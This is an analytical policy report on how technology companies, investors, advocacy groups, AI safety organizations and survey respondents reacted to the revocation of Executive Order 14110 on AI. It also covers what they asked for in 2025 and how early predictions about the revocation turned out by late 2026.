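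Some large users of AI also wrote to the White House that month. JPMorgan Chase and Uber argued that existing laws already covered most of the risks, and both wanted federal law to override differing state rules, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. JPMorgan also wanted competing lenders that are not banks to meet the same standards as banks when they use AI to decide on credit.

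### Investors, start-ups and chip makers

Some venture capitalists were harsher about the order than most large companies. In the summer of 2024, Marc Andreessen, who also sits on Meta's board, complained about the idea that the country would "deliberately hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while China moved ahead. The Associated Press quoted him in a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer published as *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025).

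The same report includes an interview with Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale, which supplied data for training AI models. Wang was in Washington for Trump's inauguration and was optimistic about the new administration. He called Biden's order too long but declined to name anything harmful in it, and he said there were parts "that we strongly agree with".

Smaller companies often had different complaints from larger ones. Ian Swanson, whose start-up Protect AI secured other companies' AI systems, told FedScoop in 2023 that the order was a good first step but that the White House had listened too much to the biggest three or five technology firms. The French start-up Mistral asked the Trump administration in 2025 for antitrust enforcement to help small firms compete. Biden had encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to do much the same, and the software association that represents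 Google had objected. On competition, revoking the order was better for established companies than for their challengers.

Chip makers gained little from the revocation. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 required companies to report very large computing clusters they owned, but not chip sales. Nvidia's main dispute with Biden was over a separate January 2025 rule on chip exports, which stayed in force until May.

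### What the leading AI companies asked for in 2025

AI companies used the consultation on the AI Action Plan to say what they wanted in place of Biden's policies. The table lists the main requests of five of them.

| Company | Testing | Reporting | State laws | Chip and model exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Voluntary tests, arranged through the Commerce Department | Voluntary sharing, with strong protection for company information | Relief from state rules on frontier model security for companies that take part | Keep the three tiers of countries but put more in the top one |
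| Anthropic | Keep the AI Safety Institute; require tests if the evidence shows critical risks | Encourage companies to share more about testing and security | No request to override them | Tighten limits on middle-tier countries and on Nvidia's H20 chip |
| Google | Voluntary tests led by NIST, which other countries would accept | Model cards and technical reports, but no broad legal mandates | Federal law to override those on frontier models | Reduce the burden on American cloud companies |
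| Meta | Not a main request | Not a main request | Warned that differing rules raise costs | No controls on open models |
| Microsoft | Not a main request | Not a main request | Not a main request | More countries in the top tier; better enforcement of data center security |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all wanted the government to keep testing advanced models, but it was not certain to do so. The AI Safety Institute had only about 30 employees, and Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) reported that the revocation had left its future in doubt.

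The three companies had different ideas about how the tests should work. Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI, proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would deal with the federal government through one "front door", perhaps a redesigned AI Safety Institute. Participating companies would get classified information about threats and an easier path to government contracts. The scheme Trump set up in June 2026 is similarly voluntary.

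Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) suggested that NIST lead voluntary tests in subjects where the government has unusual expertise, such as nuclear weapons. Google also wanted an international norm of "home government" testing. A company would work with its own government on an assessment, and other countries would accept the result, so Google would not have to go through separate tests in every market.

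Anthropic went further than the other two. In its *Request for Information (RFI) on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025), it asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on the agreements the institute had signed with developers. It also wrote that companies like itself should be required to test their systems if there was evidence of critical risks to national security, but thought the government first needed the ability to collect that evidence.

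All three companies presented testing mainly as a matter of national security. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* noted how rarely they used the word "safety", which Vice President JD Vance had recently dismissed as "hand-wringing". Platformer counted one use in OpenAI's submission, which contains at least three. But two of those are about representing American companies' interests abroad, and the third is in the AI Safety Institute's name.

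None of the three asked Trump to restore compulsory reports. Google opposed legal mandates that could reveal trade secrets or show adversaries how to get around a model's protections. It preferred model cards, short public documents about how a model works and how well it performs, and called them "already an industry norm". Anthropic wanted the administration to encourage companies to share more about how they develop, test and secure their models, roughly the subjects section 4.2 had covered. After the Action Plan came out in July 2025, Anthropic still called transparency standards a crucial next step.

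OpenAI and Google both wanted protection from state laws. Lehane counted 781 state AI bills and proposed exempting companies that joined OpenAI's voluntary partnership from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress, so Meyer (2025) was only half right to write in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that OpenAI did not want federal legislation. Google asked for an act of Congress to override state laws and for a national privacy law. Anthropic made no such request.

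The companies disagreed most sharply over the January 2025 export rule, which divided the world into three tiers. Fewer than twenty countries were in the top tier and could buy unlimited American AI chips. Most others were in the middle tier and faced limits, while China and a few other countries were in the bottom tier.

OpenAI and Microsoft wanted the government to move more countries into the top tier. Microsoft also asked it to spend more on enforcing the requirement that the most advanced chips go only to data centers the government had certified as secure. Google supported the rule's national security goals but thought it put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. Meta argued that export controls on open models would let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek set the world's standards.

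Anthropic wanted stricter export controls. The rule let buyers in middle-tier countries order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a government review. Anthropic feared that smugglers would use this exemption and asked the administration to lower the limit. It also wanted the administration to stop sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. The H20 is worse than the H100 for the first stage of training, but Anthropic said it is very good at generating text, which developers now do in large quantities during later stages of training.

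These positions fit each company's business quite closely. Microsoft and Google sold computing power around the world, so limits on foreign data centers would cost them sales. Meta gave its models away and could not easily control who downloaded them. Anthropic did not sell chips or run a global cloud business, so it had less to lose from strict controls, which could also hold back its Chinese competitors.

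Anthropic and Google also asked Trump to keep some of Biden's AI policies. Anthropic recommended the October 2024 national security memorandum and its accompanying framework as a basis for government purchases of AI. Google wanted to preserve existing rules on risky uses of AI in national security, apparently meaning the same framework. Trump kept both documents until June 2026.

### Whether the order had held back innovation

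Executive Order 14110 placed little direct burden on AI developers. For almost a year, a handful of the largest had to answer the government's questions about their models. The order gave most AI companies no new legal duties. A Department of Health and Human Services rule did bind makers of certified health software, but revoking the order did not end it.

No company appears to have published what the reports cost it. The best official figure is the estimate by the Bureau of Industry and Security that its proposed quarterly reports would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. If each hour cost $200, the total would be:

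5,000 × $200 = $1 million a year

Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in its 2025 fiscal year. Even if the cost to the whole industry were $100 million, a hundred times the Bureau's estimate, it would be about 0.1% of that amount.

The critics' better argument is that uncertainty about future rules did more damage than the paperwork. Chilson (2024) told Congress that the order would likely "add regulatory burdens to AI and to software development generally". Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that had a more favorable view of the order, said in 2023 that companies would have to "navigate uncharted waters" because good methods for red-teaming and for detecting AI-generated content did not yet exist. An investor who expected a licensing system might have avoided a promising start-up, and a count of hours spent on forms would not include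 that loss. These were predictions, however, and neither Chilson nor Omaar later identified investments that the order had prevented.

The revocation had no clear effect on investment either. Microsoft published its $80 billion plan while the order was still in force. The day after the revocation, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centers and the electricity to run them. A project of that size takes far longer than a day to arrange, so the revocation cannot have caused it. But both announcements came after Trump won the election, and the companies may have taken into account his promise to repeal the order.

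Later spending figures do not show whether Microsoft increased its planned investment in the United States. In January the company said that more than half of its planned $80 billion in spending would go to the country. In April, PYMNTS reported that Microsoft was investing more than $50 billion in American AI infrastructure in 2025. The two figures may describe the same plans, since both are minimums and the January figure covers a fiscal year that ended in June.

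Several companies named energy as an obstacle to AI development. Google wrote in March 2025 that a shortage of new energy supply was "the core constraint" on building AI infrastructure in the near term. Anthropic asked for 50 additional gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, and Amazon wanted the government to speed up nuclear projects and new transmission lines. Others complained about copyright, chip exports and state laws. The companies' silence on the 2023 order does not prove it was harmless, since they had little reason to complain about a federal duty that had already ended. Still, if the order had been a major obstacle, one might expect them to have described what its revocation allowed them to do.

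The revocation did not visibly change when companies released their models, and the order had never required them to get approval first. If developers moved faster in 2025, competition is a more likely cause than the revocation. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same month the order was revoked, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane cited it as a sign that America's lead over China was narrowing.

A proper test of the order's effect would compare companies that had to report with similar ones that did not. This is probably impossible because very few companies had to report, their answers to the government are secret, and they were much larger than the rest. The revocation also came within weeks of Stargate, DeepSeek's success and the new chip rule. These events could easily hide a small effect on investment, but the evidence does not suggest a large one.

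### What companies continued to do voluntarily

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told IAPP in January 2025 that the country was in "a live experiment". The industry had long argued that it could follow many principles of good AI governance without being forced to. He expected the revocation to encourage companies to pause their safety measures and resist working with safety institutes around the world.

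Government testing continued, at least of Anthropic's models. The company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, five weeks after the reporting duty ended. It told the White House that the model had become better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development. Anthropic had found this in its own tests and confirmed it in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes. Some of this testing may have happened before the revocation, but Anthropic asked for the arrangement to continue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept voluntary agreements as part of the American institute's work when he renamed it in June.

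Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made public commitments to the Biden administration before Biden signed Executive Order 14110. These commitments did not depend on the order and remained after it was revoked. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by AI developers, continued to develop shared practices for managing serious risks and described this work in its *FMF Response* (2025).

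Some companies published more than before. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), released in April 2025 as part of a voluntary international scheme, describes how the company identifies and manages AI risks. The report is public, unlike the confidential answers that companies gave the Commerce Department. But it covers Microsoft's general practices, whereas the 2023 reporting requirement also covered training plans for particular models.

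Meta published its first framework for managing the risks of frontier models in February 2025. Meta, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others had promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks, so Meta's had little to do with Biden's order or its revocation.

Other companies loosened their policies. In February 2025, Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous abilities in its models. The new version allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar protections. It also no longer includes persuasion among the dangers OpenAI tracks under the framework.

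Google cited global competition in AI as the reason for its change, and OpenAI's new clause depends on what its rivals do. Neither company gave the revocation as a reason. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 would not have stopped either change, because it required reports without setting a minimum standard for safeguards. But it would have required OpenAI to keep reporting to the government on its most powerful models, even if the company later told the public less.

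## How civil-rights groups and AI safety researchers reacted

Civil-rights, consumer and labor groups mostly condemned the revocation because they feared it would leave people with less protection from AI that already affected jobs, housing and public benefits. AI safety groups worried more about losing information on the most powerful models, and their first reactions were milder. Some in both camps pointed out that agencies had already finished most of the work Executive Order 14110 required. Supporters of the revocation replied that Biden had gone beyond his authority and that Congress should decide how to regulate AI.

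### Civil-rights, consumer and labor groups

Alondra Nelson, who had helped shape Biden's AI policy as acting director of the White House science office, criticized the revocation the day it happened. In the Center for American Progress' *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*, she called it "self-defeating for our country and dangerous for our people". She objected that Trump had no replacement ready, and questioned whether it was "too much to ask" for AI developers to be open about their safety tests.

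Consumer groups were at least as harsh. In *Trump Revokes Biden's EO on AI, Increasing Risk to Americans*, Public Citizen co-president Robert Weissman called the revocation "a giant handout to Trump's new techbro friends." Nicole Gill, who runs a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said people would lose protections, including those against AI fraud, discrimination in housing and criminal justice, and unsafe AI tools in healthcare (Accountable Tech, 2025). She added that developers would no longer have to "test or report" the security threats their models posed. She was right about reporting, but section 4.2 of the 2023 order had required companies to report test results without explicitly ordering them to run tests.

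On 31 January 2025 the privacy group EPIC (2025) called Trump's policy "irresponsible" and argued there was no evidence that "basic transparency, reporting, and risk acknowledgement" had slowed the spread of AI. That is a fair point, though a small effect would have been hard to detect.

Two lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, Akselrod and Venzke, described the harms in more detail in an article from Trump's first weeks in office. They wrote that software was ranking some job applicants below equally qualified rivals, and that people were losing benefits because of mistaken fraud warnings. They also worried about a new Trump order that told agencies to "integrate modern technology" into federal hiring. They suspected this meant automated video interviews and chatbots, but the passages they quoted do not mention either.

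The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) was calmer. Its chief executive, Alexandra Reeve Givens, said in an Associated Press report published by The Philadelphia Inquirer that "the executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded." She thought companies, agencies and states could keep using the reports produced under the order. Givens also said agencies' work had been "largely in line with" Trump's first-term priorities, in a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*.

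CDT had a practical reason to stress continuity, because it was trying to persuade officials to keep the guidance on federal AI use, the national security memorandum and NIST's work on testing. Officials were more likely to keep safeguards they could present as Trump's own policy. In a letter to supporters that month, CDT noted that Trump had ordered officials to review and revise, "rather than scrap altogether", the guidance on federal AI use.

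The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, welcomed Biden's order in October 2023, when its president, Liz Shuler, called it "pioneering" (AFL-CIO (2023)). It published its own agenda, the Workers First Initiative on AI, on 15 October 2025, according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025). Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, warned of algorithms that set "brutal production quotas", robots that threaten careers, and employers that invade workers' privacy. In the AFL-CIO announcement, she accused Trump and Vice President JD Vance of giving technology executives a "green light to bulldoze" workers' rights and jobs.

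### The case for the safeguards, and the reply

The civil-rights argument is that employers and agencies already use AI to make decisions about people, and some of those decisions will be wrong or discriminatory. Laws against discrimination apply, but rejected applicants often do not know that software scored them, so they have little evidence for a complaint. Testing a system before use and telling people about it can therefore expose mistakes that lawsuits would miss. Akselrod and Venzke added that these checks keep agencies from wasting money on tools that do not work. Nelson told the Associated Press that people who distrust AI are less likely to adopt it, so companies benefit from safeguards too.

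Adam Thierer gave the fullest reply in *Trump's New AI Executive Order Begins Undoing Biden's Bureaucratic Mess*, published by the R Street Institute. He called Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based" and said Biden had pushed "too far, too fast". He wanted officials to return to guidance OMB issued in 2020, during Trump's first term. In it, OMB told agencies not to hold AI to "an impossibly high standard" and to consider voluntary standards, pilot programs and "forbearing from new regulations". This implies that agencies should rely on existing law until they have evidence that it is inadequate.

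Thierer's argument applies better to private companies than to the government's own AI. He complained that Biden's OMB memoranda encouraged agencies to "micromanage AI developments" although Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. But the two memoranda that Trump told OMB to revise set rules for agencies' own systems, which a president can supervise without a new law. Congress had also required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. The 2020 guidance covered the regulation of AI applications instead.

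Trump's April 2025 order on disparate impact also weakened the claim that existing law was enough, because people suing over a biased hiring tool could expect less help from the government.

### AI safety researchers and policy groups

AI safety groups reacted differently from one another. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, reported the revocation without criticizing it. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #46* called the revocation the new administration's "most significant official action on AI policy so far", but gave more space to Biden's rule on chip exports and to a difficult new test for AI models.

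Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which wants enforceable rules for advanced AI, was cautiously hopeful. On 20 January its executive director, Eric Gastfriend, said there was still "a strong foundation for Trump to advance American AI policy", which he dated to Trump's first term (MacKenzie, *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*). Three days later he called the replacement order "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy (O'Brien and Parvini).

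Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) explained its mild reaction in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, which concluded that the revocation's "immediate impact is limited". ARI expected finished products such as NIST's Generative AI Profile to survive, but thought guidelines, continuing programs and regulations were more vulnerable. It may also have held back for tactical reasons, since it hoped the new administration would keep the AI Safety Institute.

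Others treated the loss as more serious. According to the summary above Frazier's 21 January article, Trump had reversed the creation of "infrastructure for testing frontier AI models". This was too broad, because the AI Safety Institute did not depend on the order. In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had asked the Commerce Department to strengthen the reporting rules by letting AI companies' employees report too. Trump's revocation ended the companies' duty to report.

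Some AI specialists thought Biden's order was poorly designed. *White House Orders Muscular AI Policy*, from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, criticized Biden for trying to prevent "hypothetical, rather than actual, AI risks". It called the amount of computing used in training a "poorly thought-out proxy" for danger.

The best argument for the reporting duty is that it warns the government early. If a developer discovers in testing that a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, the government needs to know early enough to prepare defenses before release. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot take them back. Companies may share test results voluntarily, but those with the most worrying results also have the most to lose by sharing them. A legal duty removes that choice, and reports cost very little compared with training the model.

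Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, thought safety advocates had the wrong priorities. He celebrated the end of an order that "AI doomers & decels" had worked for, and argued that faster innovation was the answer to most of AI's current problems (The Washington Times (2025)). That is a reasonable answer to unreliable chatbots but a poor one to the risk of weapons, because a more capable model could also be more useful to an attacker.

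The objection to computing thresholds is stronger, because a model's size doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is. But Biden had told the Commerce Department to update the threshold, so officials could have improved it without ending the reporting requirement.

ARI and Thierer both wanted Congress to decide the AI Safety Institute's legal footing, though for different reasons. Thierer wanted lawmakers to authorize the institute and define its powers if they really thought it was necessary. ARI had already led a campaign for such a law with ITI, a technology trade group, and more than 45 organizations had joined, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir. ARI warned that closing the institute would "create a vacuum" that would hurt both industry and the public.

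### The People's AI Action Plan

In July 2025, more than 90 organizations launched the People's AI Action Plan, a rival to the White House's AI Action Plan. New America's *OTI Joins Organizations in Signing onto the People's AI Action Plan* (2025) is dated 22 July, the day before the White House released its plan. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, described the rival plan as a "direct counter-weight" to Trump's agenda.

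The launch announcement is closer to a statement of principles than a plan. In it, the coalition called for good jobs, safe online spaces for children, affordable clean energy and relief from technology monopolies, but left the "concrete pathways" to its member organizations. The announcement contains no request for Trump to restore Biden's order. In one respect, the coalition wanted more than Biden had offered, saying that workers, teachers and affected communities must drive decisions about where AI is used, which could include never using some technologies.

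The coalition included labor, environmental, consumer and technology policy groups. Cathy Kennedy, president of National Nurses United, objected to patients becoming "guinea pigs for unregulated and untested AI technology". KeShaun Pearson of Memphis Community Against Pollution blamed AI data centers for environmental damage. CDT, EPIC, Public Citizen, Accountable Tech and the Service Employees International Union also joined.

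The list of members at the launch does not include the ACLU, the AFL-CIO, ARI, the Center for AI Safety or the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The plan was therefore mainly a response from consumer, labor and civil-rights groups, with little sign of an alliance with the best-known AI safety organizations.

Civil-rights groups also criticized the White House plan and the accompanying order on ideological bias. "There is no such thing as woke AI," said Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of The Leadership Conference (2025), a coalition of civil-rights organizations. She distinguished instead between AI that discriminates and AI that "actually works for real people".

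### What opinion surveys found

The AI Policy Institute, which favors stronger AI safety rules, conducted the most direct poll on repeal in July 2024, shortly after the Republican Party promised it in its platform. The institute surveyed nearly 1,000 people online. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson 2024) reported that 43% of Republicans favored repealing Biden's order, 20 points more than the share of Democrats who did. The article did not quote the question or give the overall result. The remaining Republicans did not necessarily oppose repeal, because many may have been unsure, as 29% of all respondents were on another question about regulation.

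When Executive Order 14110 was new, an AI Policy Institute poll found that 69% of voters, including 64% of Republicans, supported it and 15% opposed it (*Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations*). Few people read executive orders, so answers to such polls probably depend heavily on how the pollster describes the order.

Another of its polls happened to coincide with the revocation. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) gives the dates as 19 to 21 January 2025, with an online sample of 1,228 people and a margin of error of 3.5 points. The results in Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* do not include a question on the revocation:

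| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety requirements and government approval before release, or no regulation of developers | 73% to 7%, with 20% unsure |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 48% to 18% |
| Congress authorizing the AI Safety Institute | 56% in favor |
| Mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI companies | 68% in favor, 9% opposed |

The 73% is weak evidence of what people thought of Biden's order. The option they chose combined safety standards with approval by a government board, while the order required reports but not approval. The alternative put all regulation on users, so someone who wanted only modest rules might have picked the stricter option because it was closer to their view.

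Gallup found a similar preference in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on technology and national competitiveness. Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The result is more convincing because the question included the possibility of slower development.

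The Institute for Family Studies, working with YouGov, polled 1,000 Americans in May 2026 and found that 82% of voters wanted the White House to vet AI systems for safety (Mitchell, 2026, *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order*). ARI also reported strong support for testing among Republicans (Rocco, *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*).

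The AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about a "formal review process" on 10 and 11 June, days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that 68% were in favor, including 64% of Republicans. The sample was not obviously tilted against Trump, since 41% viewed him favorably and 42% viewed Biden favorably (AI Policy Institute (2026)). The poll suggests that many of Trump's voters liked the idea of federal checks on AI, even though he had kept a promise to repeal Biden's.

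### States, Congress and the courts

Opponents of the revocation had little hope of reversing it in court, because Biden's order created no enforceable rights. Private lawsuits such as *Mobley v. Workday* continued under older discrimination laws. Some critics raised constitutional objections to Trump's later policies, for instance in Tech Policy Press' *Trump AI Action Plan Raises Legal Questions, Potentially Violates Constitution*.

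Gill had urged Congress to replace the order with "comprehensive legislation", but advocates spent much of 2025 trying to stop Congress from blocking state AI laws. That summer, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters of the ban then tried several times to attach it to the annual defense bill and failed, according to The Leadership Conference (2025).

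The White House kept trying to discourage state AI laws by other means. EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that the July plan revived parts of the failed ban by linking federal money to states' AI rules. The ACLU accused Trump of thwarting Congress's decision. When Trump signed his December order against state laws, Maya Wiley, president of The Leadership Conference, called it "another free pass for tech companies". She said her group could never support a ban on local protections without federal ones in place, according to *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order*, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights.

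Unions also turned to the states. In the summer of 2025, the AFL-CIO set up a task force to campaign for state and local AI laws. The federation said that by October, all 50 states had considered AI bills and about 40 had passed some. Shuler joined union leaders from five states in Sacramento to ask for more AI laws, as described in the AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*.

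The results disappointed some of them. At the federation's convention in June 2026, Shuler complained of a "dearth of leadership" from elected officials. Lynch criticized an AI order by Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, as "just more research" (Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026)). AI safety groups had more success in the states than unions did, since the laws in California, New York and Illinois deal directly with the most powerful models.

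### How the early predictions turned out

Critics and supporters made several predictions in January 2025 that can now be checked against later events. Three come from sources already described. The others come from the law firm DLA Piper's *White House AI Executive Order sets its sights on free-market innovation* (2025) and from Daniel Cochrane of the conservative Heritage Foundation, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* (2025).

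| Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 | Did it follow from the revocation? |
|---|---|---|
| Protections against AI discrimination would disappear (Accountable Tech) | Partly right: agencies withdrew much of their guidance, but the laws remained | Only in part; other Trump orders and general deregulation mattered more |
| The AI Safety Institute would continue, at least with a new name (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | Right: it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 | No; the Commerce Department created and renamed it under its own powers |
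| The reporting rule was unlikely to survive in its current form (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | Right so far: the Commerce Department has not finalized it | Largely; the revocation removed the instruction behind it |
| States might regulate AI more (DLA Piper) | Right: California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier models | Hard to say; states were already active, and Congress had passed no national law |
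| Trump's actions would clear a path for AI innovation (Cochrane) | American AI advanced quickly, but in June 2026 export controls forced two models offline | No clear evidence that it did |

ARI made the most accurate forecasts, probably because it looked at the legal basis of each program. But it was too pessimistic about the pilot that gives researchers computing power, which it thought might stop accepting new projects. The number of research teams in the pilot has roughly quadrupled since October 2024.

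Nelson told the Associated Press that "in 60 days, we'll know" whose rights and safety the administration wanted to protect, referring to the deadline for revising OMB's memoranda. OMB took 70 days, and the result was mixed. The ACLU welcomed the continued requirements for monitoring, appeals and human oversight, but regretted that agencies no longer had to tell people about adverse decisions made by AI. The result was still better than its lawyers had feared a few weeks earlier. The revisions stemmed from Trump's replacement order, since the old memoranda had stayed in force after the revocation.

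Later reporting gives some support to Weissman's claim that Trump was serving technology companies. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that David Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg helped persuade Trump not to sign an AI testing order in May 2026. But Trump signed a version of it twelve days later, and that same month his administration used export controls against Anthropic.

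EPIC's warning that the loss of safeguards would worsen existing harms is much harder to check. No national count appears to exist of people who lose jobs, loans or benefits because of faulty AI, and cases within the federal government are harder to find without notices of adverse decisions.
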